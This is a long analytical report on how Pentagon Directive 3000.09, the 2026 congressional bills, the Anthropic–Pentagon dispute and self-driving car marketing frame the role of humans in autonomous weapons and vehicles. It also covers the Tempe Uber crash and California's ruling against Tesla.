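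The "killer robots" frame doesn't seem to explain the failure either. A calmer name might have spared campaigners some ridicule, but the November dispute was over the word "negotiate", and Russia would have had the same veto whatever the campaign was called. The campaign blames a small group of states for abusing the consensus rule, in a statement that Sharing4Good republished as *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. That explanation accounts for the outcome better than media coverage does.

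A reasonable argument for consensus is that a treaty the United States and Russia reject would not bind two of the countries most likely to use the weapons, whereas a text they had accepted might restrain them a little. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties instead left the CCW, negotiated among willing governments and hoped that stigma against the weapons would influence the countries that did not join.

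Løvold thinks that governments serious about autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. That would also show how firm their support is. Governments risk very little by backing a treaty while Russia is certain to block it. Outside the CCW, the 98 states would have to agree on which weapons to give up, and some of them are allies of the United States.

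## United States rules on autonomous weapons: what the documents say and how they are reported

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control". Its preferred wording comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. People whose work depends on the directive have said that it requires a human in the loop, although it is public, can be read in an hour, and does not contain that phrase.

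### What the directive says

The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself after activation. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" arrangements. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank.

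Under the Pentagon's directive, the same uncrewed armed boat can be a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. It is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out an enemy flotilla and the boat then follows it, aims and times its fire. It is autonomous if it patrols a stretch of sea and attacks any warship of a certain class. Some homing missiles also count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the missile will find only the targets the crew chose. A reporter therefore can't always tell from a technical description whether a weapon is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense.

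The central rule applies to both kinds of weapon. Their design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this rule by allowing people to use their judgment, even if they don't, although another clause requires them to use the weapons lawfully and "with appropriate care". The rule does not require anyone to approve each attack. The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment".

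The testing rules are more specific. Weapons must go through realistic tests against adversaries who adapt to them. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. Trained operators need displays that show the state of the system and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology also has to be "explainable by relevant personnel". The Pentagon had used "explainable" in its own policy for more than three years when Russia, India and Israel objected at the UN talks in September 2026 that the term was unclear.

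Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officials review the weapon once before formal development and again before troops use it, checking seven points each time. In the first review they ask, for example, whether the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second they ask whether engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

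| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a staffed base or crewed vehicle by shooting at objects, in a sudden or overwhelming attack | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a deployed crewless vehicle by shooting at objects | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that targets people | Yes, twice |
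| Mines and cyberweapons | The directive doesn't apply |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules or the requirement for human judgment.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, but an individual system that fails its review may not go ahead. A short, accurate description is that the Pentagon allows autonomous weapons and requires its top officials to approve the more contentious ones.

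### How the policy became a "human in the loop" rule

In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the US military's defences against drones, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He added that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point.

Two months later, General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said that for a lethal attack on a person, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". The news site Breaking Defense reported the remark and described the requirement as "official Defense Department policy".

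Gregory Allen, who directed a project on AI governance at the Washington think tank CSIS, corrected these statements in 2022 in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He wrote that the colonel was "simply wrong" and that no Pentagon policy contained such a requirement. Under the policy, a supervised gun that shoots down drones to protect a base is expressly exempt from senior review, and Allen found it remarkable that an officer responsible for counter-drone technology believed the policy forbade it.

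The general's remark is less clearly a mistake. He said this was "where I draw the line" and that he thought it "well within our current policies". He may have meant his own line was stricter than the policy but compatible with it, since a commander can refuse to use a weapon that the rules allow. If so, Breaking Defense reported one general's preference as a rule for the whole military.

This case differs from the usual picture of careless journalists frightening the public. Breaking Defense is a specialist outlet, and its source was a general. The error made American policy sound more restrictive than it was, which would have falsely reassured readers worried about killer robots.

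The confusion may have made the policy more precise. Allen had asked the Pentagon to publish a diagram showing which weapons need senior review, and to explain whether engineers must repeat the review each time they retrain a weapon's software. The 2023 version contains a flow chart and requires a new review only when changes "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the text, says the gap in understanding alone made an update worthwhile. The Pentagon would have had to revisit the directive anyway, because its rules require it to cancel, extend or revise each directive within ten years.

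### Three myths and an undefined standard

The new version did not end the confusion. In 2025, Horowitz listed three myths about the directive:

1. It prohibits some or all autonomous weapons.
2. It requires a human in the loop for each attack.
3. It regulates research, experiments and prototypes.

He is right about the first two. He adds that his office deliberately left out "human in the loop" because people used the phrase in too many ways. The one exception he mentions is outside the directive, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where the Pentagon promises to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

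His third correction goes slightly too far. Senior review does begin only at formal development, so a laboratory can build and test a prototype without it. But the Department of Defense text applies to "design" and "development" in general, and its definition of fielding includes prototypes that troops use in operations. If the Pentagon sent experimental drones to a war zone, it could not skip the second review by calling them prototypes.

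Horowitz also claims that the myths are holding the US military back, because developers avoid autonomy for fear of bureaucratic obstacles that don't exist. This is plausible, and it could affect someone like Colonel Pelini, since an officer who thinks a weapon is illegal under Pentagon rules will not ask industry to build it. But Horowitz names no weapon that was delayed or cancelled for this reason.

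Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through senior review, and took this as proof of how demanding the process was. But a Pentagon spokesperson had said in 2019, as Human Rights Watch reports, that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". If no weapon needed a review, the lack of attempts is weak evidence that the process, or a myth about it, deterred developers. When asked in 2023 whether any weapon had since gone through the review, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

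Slow progress has other explanations. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the stated purpose of the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026, was to address a purchasing system that could not keep up with technology. Contracts, budgets or software that doesn't work can delay a programme even if everyone involved has read the directive.

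Horowitz's former job means he knows well what the drafters intended, but it also makes him a less independent judge of how well the policy works. He calls the senior review a "simple checklist" that any sound weapon should pass, whereas Allen called the earlier version "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz wants the military to adopt more autonomy, which gives him a reason to present the process as light, but he also wants to reassure critics, which gives him a reason to present it as strict.

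Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not say what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who determines it. The first objection is correct. Horowitz explains the standard as an informed human decision before the use of force. That definition would be easy to add to the glossary but would exclude very few weapons.

The second half is only partly correct. If a weapon needs senior review, three named officials must verify that it allows appropriate judgment, but no equivalent group has to do this for exempt weapons. The reviews are also not public, so outsiders can't learn what the standard means from past decisions, the way they can with the legal standard of "reasonable care".

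Some of the wording changes that Human Rights Watch found between the two versions matter more than others. The 2012 text aimed to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while the 2023 text asks for "sufficient confidence". This duty is weaker but more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave. The revision also dropped the word "human" from "human operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but this makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as "a person".

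The Pentagon also deleted a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official explained that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Pakistan drew the same distinction at the UN. It matters because a standard that mentions only judgment can allow a missile that nobody can recall.

Even close readers can misread this document. Human Rights Watch describes one of the exemptions for defensive weapons as covering semi-autonomous systems, but the wording in the text is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". This error makes the exemption look narrower than it is.

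### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo on AI, and by February it was in a public dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. According to Anthropic's chief executive, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their products. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Amodei refused to allow Anthropic's products to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

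Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He added that these systems lacked the judgment of trained soldiers and that the necessary guardrails didn't exist yet. Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable for the Pentagon, which had not accepted the offer.

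Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and its moral objection would remain even if the weapons became more accurate. Anthropic's main objection is that the technology is not yet good enough. An article that describes both as opponents of "killer robots" omits this difference.

The two sides also use different definitions. Amodei describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is broader because it includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode is autonomous under the directive, but not obviously "fully autonomous" in Amodei's sense.

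The dispute shows why the myth that policy requires a human in the loop matters outside the Pentagon. The directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so "any lawful use" could include them. If military policy required a person to approve each attack, Anthropic's exception for weapons would have restricted the Pentagon very little.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which weapons the military uses. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The directive's tests are also supposed to catch unreliable systems, whoever supplies the software. But a developer may know better than its customer how its product fails, and companies can normally decline to sell something for a purpose they consider unsafe.

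Amodei says the Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of its safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, since the Pentagon would be labeling the company a danger while treating its product as essential. He also says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, neither exception had so far interfered with the military's use of its models, so the argument was mostly about what the Pentagon might want to do later. These claims are one party's account of the negotiation.

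### Bills and headlines in June 2026

The directive is only a policy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon could rewrite the directive at any time "with no vote in Congress". In early June, several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills that would put rules on military AI into law.

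Some headlines made these bills sound much simpler than they were. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would require, for a range of serious decisions, designated people with documented authority and "the practical ability to override or terminate the system". That could equally describe a human on the loop, which a reader could work out from the article's description but not from its headline.

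The official purpose of U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is to set "design and safety requirements" for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The headline of The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* presented the bill as an effort to ban AI from making life-and-death military decisions. The article itself mentions whistleblower protection, regular reports to Congress and a review of weapons already in service.

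The Senate Armed Services Committee then put its own rules into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported this on 17 June. According to its first paragraphs, which are more careful than the headline, the bill would essentially ban AI from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". An autonomous weapon that allows such judgment would be legal, and Pentagon policy had required that judgment since 2012.

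Bloomberg Law's headline presents the text as a ban on killer robots, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. It reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### The committee's text, clause by clause

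The Arms Control Association says the text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the text into the draft. Much of it develops ideas already in the directive.

| Senate committee text, June 2026 | Closest rule in the 2023 directive |
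|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the system | Some weapons need supervision to escape senior review, but others may work without it |
| People have a way to intervene or terminate | Clear procedures to deactivate functions |
| Fail-safes enable manual control | The weapon stops or asks for input if it can't keep to the intended time and area |
| Controllers get adequate monitoring data | "Transparent feedback on system status" |
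| Records of target selection data and logic | Technology that relevant staff can audit |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Data collection after fielding, but no shared repository |
| No use of AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch | None |

The directive says that a weapon's design must allow people to exercise judgment. The committee's text would have the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise" it, which is a stronger duty because giving them the opportunity would not be enough. The text would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". That phrase comes from the title of Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), and resembles the language Horowitz recommends. The phrase adds little by itself, since someone is responsible for almost any weapon.

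The supervision and termination clauses could exclude the most weapons. Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) says that under the Coons–Reed bill, operators must be able to "manually disengage or deactivate any deployed AI-enabled system". Read literally, this would rule out AI-guided missiles that nobody can recall and drones without a radio link, like those reportedly used near Bakhmut. But according to the same summary, the bill also directs the Pentagon to use autonomy "to the fullest extent practicable", and one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy is that jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its operator.

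The sponsors may have intended the duty to be temporary. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo that describes the bill as requiring oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". This is close to Anthropic's position. The experiments on human supervisors also give it some support, since people on average made the results worse when the machine was more accurate than they were. But someone would have to choose the threshold, and a weapon that is reliable in the desert may not be reliable in a city.

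The fail-safe clause calls for mechanisms that enable manual control. That makes sense for a gun on a ship, where a sailor can take over. But nobody can take over a drone that has lost its signal, and a safer response might be for it to land, return or destroy itself. If "fail-safe" means only a switch to manual control, the clause fits some weapons badly. The directive's rule that a weapon must either stop or request input suits both the gun and the drone better.

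Operators would have to receive "adequate" data to monitor the weapon, but the experiments on AI agents suggest that better displays alone may not help them catch more errors. Testing whether operators notice a weapon's mistakes would be a better measure of adequacy than listing what appears on their screens.

The clause on target records would require a weapon to keep the data and logic behind its choice of target, so that investigators could find out why it hit a bus instead of a tank. Image-recognition software can record the picture and its confidence that the object was a tank, but this may not explain what it mistook for a turret. A drone that explodes on impact also destroys its records unless it has already sent them elsewhere. The clause could still be useful, but both problems affect what engineers would have to build.

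An incident repository is the most promising addition, because supervisors and designers can learn from near misses without anyone having died. It would also provide evidence on whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a question on which Anthropic and the Pentagon had only their own judgments.

The committee's text would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The rule is short and absolute, and it works because it names the decision. It leaves out nuclear targeting, which Gillibrand's bill also covered. Software could therefore recommend the targets, and a president with a few minutes to decide could approve them. Automation bias would be especially dangerous in that situation.

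The committee would also write the directive's review process into law and make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If the office then failed to test weapons properly, the cause would be a lack of money and staff, which better definitions would not fix.

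These rules are fairly detailed and do more than put a slogan into law, though some of their central terms are vague. Critics on the other side mostly wanted the rules to include more. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, thought the steps in Congress left important gaps in the protection of civilians.

The public dispute with Anthropic may explain why so many senators acted at once. Their bills appeared within four months of Amodei's statement, and Bloomberg Law attributed them to "Anthropic fears" in its headline. But the defence bill comes up every year, and a presidential order gave its critics another reason to act. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported the order on 8 June, the day Coons and Reed introduced their proposal.

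The content has older sources. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from 2012, and members of both parties sought the nuclear ban in 2023. The committee's testing clause repeats the directive almost word for word, including "against adaptive adversaries". As with Europe's clause on automated decisions, copying explains the wording better than news coverage does.

Congress can also write looser language, such as the House bill's "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The popular phrase "human-in-the-loop" makes that bill less clear. The two texts may differ because of who drafted them and how closely the drafters worked from the directive, which drafting records could show.

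### The bill and the directive in December

The committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a motion to move towards debating the bill in the full Senate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against. Such motions need 60 votes. The House passed its own version on 22 July.

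On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the work of both chambers. The House released a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes sections on autonomy requirements for crewless ships and on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. A committee recommended the June clauses, and the Pentagon has to follow them only if they are in the text that becomes law.

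It is unclear which version of the directive is in force. The Arms Control Association's summer article treats the 2023 version as the existing policy. But in June, Small Wars Journal reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Hegseth about "Trump's update to Directive 3000.09", which Gallego said would increase the risk of harm to civilians. One senator's letter is weak evidence that a new text is in force, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 2023 wording still applies in full.

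The definitions are also in dispute. In July, Tan (2026) argued for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, on the grounds that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This was one commentator's proposal and does not show that the Pentagon had opened a formal review.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to build the organisation that would use the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that Pentagon leaders had set deadlines for the new command. If Congress enacts the human judgment standard, removing it will require a new law. Otherwise the Pentagon can change it by issuing another directive.

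## Self-driving cars and trucks: product names, crashes and the demand for a driver

Drivers who buy a feature called "Autopilot" have to supervise it, and may judge from the name how closely to watch the road, whereas most people who read about autonomous weapons will never operate one. Car companies choose these names, so they supply much of the framing.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

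| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or steps in briefly, as in emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, all the time |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | The system, but a person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some places or conditions | The system |
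| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | The system |

Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" are Level 2 systems, while Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the person to the machine.

Engineers complain that the SAE levels of driving automation look like marks for quality, when a Level 4 shuttle that never exceeds 25 mph may be a much simpler machine than a Level 2 car on a busy motorway. They also complain that Level 3 is difficult for people, who may stop watching but must be ready to drive again soon after an alert.

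Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised the scale because a system's level depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. The level alone can therefore mislead readers about what the human in a test car has to do. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes the intent of Uber's system as Level 4. But the system was unfinished, so someone had to watch the road at every moment, as in a Level 2 car.

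The NTSB also doubts that the levels mean much to the general public. In *Alex Roy's Glossary of BS in Mobility, Self-Driving and Autonomy (Winter 2019/2020)*, the columnist Alex Roy argues for a simpler test, under which a vehicle is autonomous only if it can drive itself without human supervision. Whether a car needs supervision is the most useful thing to tell a driver. The test works less well as a description of the whole car, since the same car might need no supervision in a motorway traffic jam and constant supervision in town.

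### What drivers infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, tested whether names affect what drivers think they may do. In 2018 it surveyed 2,005 American drivers by telephone, asking which activities would be safe while a Level 2 system was running (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). According to NOLN's *IIHS Report* (2019), the interviewers used five real names without mentioning the brands: Tesla's "Autopilot", Nissan's "ProPilot Assist", Cadillac's "Super Cruise", BMW's "Driving Assistant Plus", and "Traffic Jam Assist", which both Audi and Acura used.

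Insurance Journal (2019) reported that almost half the respondents thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", although Tesla's manual called its steering a "hands-on feature". The share was a third or less for each of the other names. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, 6 percent thought they could safely nap with "Autopilot", compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

Leaving out the brands was sensible, but it can't have removed Tesla's reputation from the results. By 2018 "Autopilot" had been in the news for years, and many respondents must have connected it with a company whose chief executive promised cars that would drive themselves. The survey therefore measured the effect of the name together with whatever people had heard about it, and doesn't show that the word alone would have had this effect. That may be good enough for a regulator, because buyers have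 heard the same things. The survey also asked about an imaginary drive, and people who tell an interviewer that napping is safe may not try it.

Another survey, by the motoring organisation AAA, is weaker evidence about names because it included no plainer name for comparison. Of the 1,003 American drivers surveyed, 40 percent expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. This shows that drivers were confused, but not that the names were the cause.

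AAA's research foundation then had 90 participants drive the same vehicle with the same Level 2 system (Singer and Jenness, 2020, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*). According to AAA, half were told that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and had an upbeat training session about its capabilities and convenience. The others were told that it was called "DriveAssist", and their training put more weight on its limits and the driver's responsibility.

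The "AutonoDrive" group ended up more confident in the system. They were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when it unexpectedly switched off and they had to take over steering and speed control (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020). At 65 mph, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds.

The AAA experiment measured behaviour in a real car, which makes it more valuable than a telephone answer. But the name and the training changed together, so the effect of the name alone is unknown and may be very small. Carpenter's test of the "killer robot" label had the opposite difficulty, since all her respondents already knew what the weapon did. The AAA experiment does show that a sales pitch can affect how people supervise a machine.

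The experiment suggests that a single drive does not clear up confusion about a system, although InsideEVs suggested that use would do so, as it did with cruise control. Participants generally grew more confident after driving, and many of the differences between the two groups persisted or increased. This makes sense if nothing went badly wrong for most of the drive, because the trip would then seem to confirm whatever drivers believed at the start.

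### Autonowashing

In *Autonowashing* (2020), Liza Dixon, who studied trust in automation as a doctoral researcher, argues that companies and the media often overstate what vehicle automation can do. She coined the title term, modelling it on "greenwashing". Gizmodo Australia quotes her description of autonowashing as a gap between how media and marketing present the technology and "its actual technical capabilities and human supervision needs".

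Autonowashing and humanwashing mislead in opposite directions. A bank that humanwashes draws attention to an employee who may have no effect, while a car company that autonowashes hides how much the car depends on its driver. According to PAVE, an educational coalition on automated vehicles, a driver who is "in the loop" in this way matters as much to safety as any processor or sensor.

Journalists also overstate how autonomous these vehicles are. Roy complains of headlines such as "Self-Driving Truck Drives Cross Country" that leave out the safety driver on board. After a crash in Tempe in 2017, a year before the fatal one, Robohub's *Self-driving cars will only work when we accept autonomy is a myth* (2017) described an Uber test car as "in driverless mode", though Uber had people in the front seats.

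Dixon's paper relies on case studies and earlier research, and does not measure how common the practice is. The word also covers both false claims and ambiguous names. An advertisement that says nobody needs to act is false, while "Autopilot" is ambiguous, since pilots supervise the autopilot in an aircraft. A critic should say which of the two a company has used, especially if a fine could follow.

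### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
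|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects something and classifies it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
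| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The software failed mainly at predicting Herzberg's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would probably travel along their lane. A person walking steadily across the road fitted neither assumption. Uber had not programmed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators occasionally met people doing so.

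Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator that it was waiting. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

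The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming ideal sensors and no reaction from the driver. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, enough to prevent the crash.

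Her job, monitoring an automated system, is also one that people do badly. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Its supervisors had video of the operators but rarely reviewed it.

### Who took the blame

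Press coverage shifted its focus between the machine, the company and the woman behind the wheel. The headline of Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn't Stop in Fatal Crash* (May 2018) suggested that the car had recognised a person and driven on. The article itself explained, more accurately, that the system had identified the pedestrian as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle. The difference matters for regulation, because a car that recognises pedestrians but doesn't stop needs a different remedy from one that can't identify what it has detected.

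By late 2019 reporters could draw on the NTSB's investigation of the fatal Uber crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* faulted Uber, the state of Arizona and the operator. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quoted the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

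The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

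Many writers treat Vasquez's case as a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The metaphor comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea, which concerned people with little control over the failure. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view and a few seconds to react. Calling her a scapegoat also leaves out her repeated choice to use her phone against company rules. But she had no say over the disabled Volvo brakes, the silent one-second delay or the empty seat beside her, any of which could have changed the outcome. It seems fair to say that she was partly to blame but received nearly all of the punishment, since the people who made those decisions faced no charges.

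The changes Uber made after the crash are a better guide to what had gone wrong than the criminal case. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It also changed the software to retain an object's path after reclassifying the object. It later limited each operator to four hours in the driver's seat per shift.

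NTSB asked federal regulators to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. It also asked Arizona to require testing applications that include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. These proposals address the system's performance and the operator's working conditions, but not the language used to describe the technology. In its 2019 report, NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no such application process after the crash.

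### Rules about words

A California law in force since January 2023 bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car is autonomous. The state's best-known case concerns earlier advertising. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first brought it in 2022 under older rules against misleading car advertisements.

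The California DMV's case against Tesla concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing broke state law, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge wrote that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity, while "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

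Tesla's defence had some force. Its lawyers argued that the advertising was free speech and that the department had ignored the warnings that came with it. The company also said that "not one single customer came forward" to complain, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. Free countries are right to be wary of officials who punish a company for a word, and buyers who read the manual learn that the driver has to pay attention.

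The lack of complaints is weak evidence, though, because a driver who wrongly believes the car can drive itself has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. Electrek, an outlet very critical of Tesla, reported that the names had at least partly confused roughly a third of buyers in the company's own poll. The warnings also appeared alongside a sentence that contradicted them.

California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot", a name the judge called ambiguous, in its California marketing, and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences. The judge had called the name "Full Self-Driving" false, but the department accepted it because Tesla had added "(Supervised)".

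Tesla then sued in the state's Superior Court to overturn the finding, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Complying and suing are less contradictory than Electrek suggests, because a company can change its advertising to keep its licence and still want to remove a finding that crash victims could use against it.

Buyers have had more trouble than the regulator. A group of them is suing over Tesla's claim that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that they can't sue as a class, because they could not show that every member had seen the claim. The judges did not decide whether the claim was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ.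 To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

The ruling depends on the difference between what a text contains and how it affects readers, a difference that also limits content analysis. Buyers who want damages as a group have to show who read the text, while a regulator can act on the text alone.

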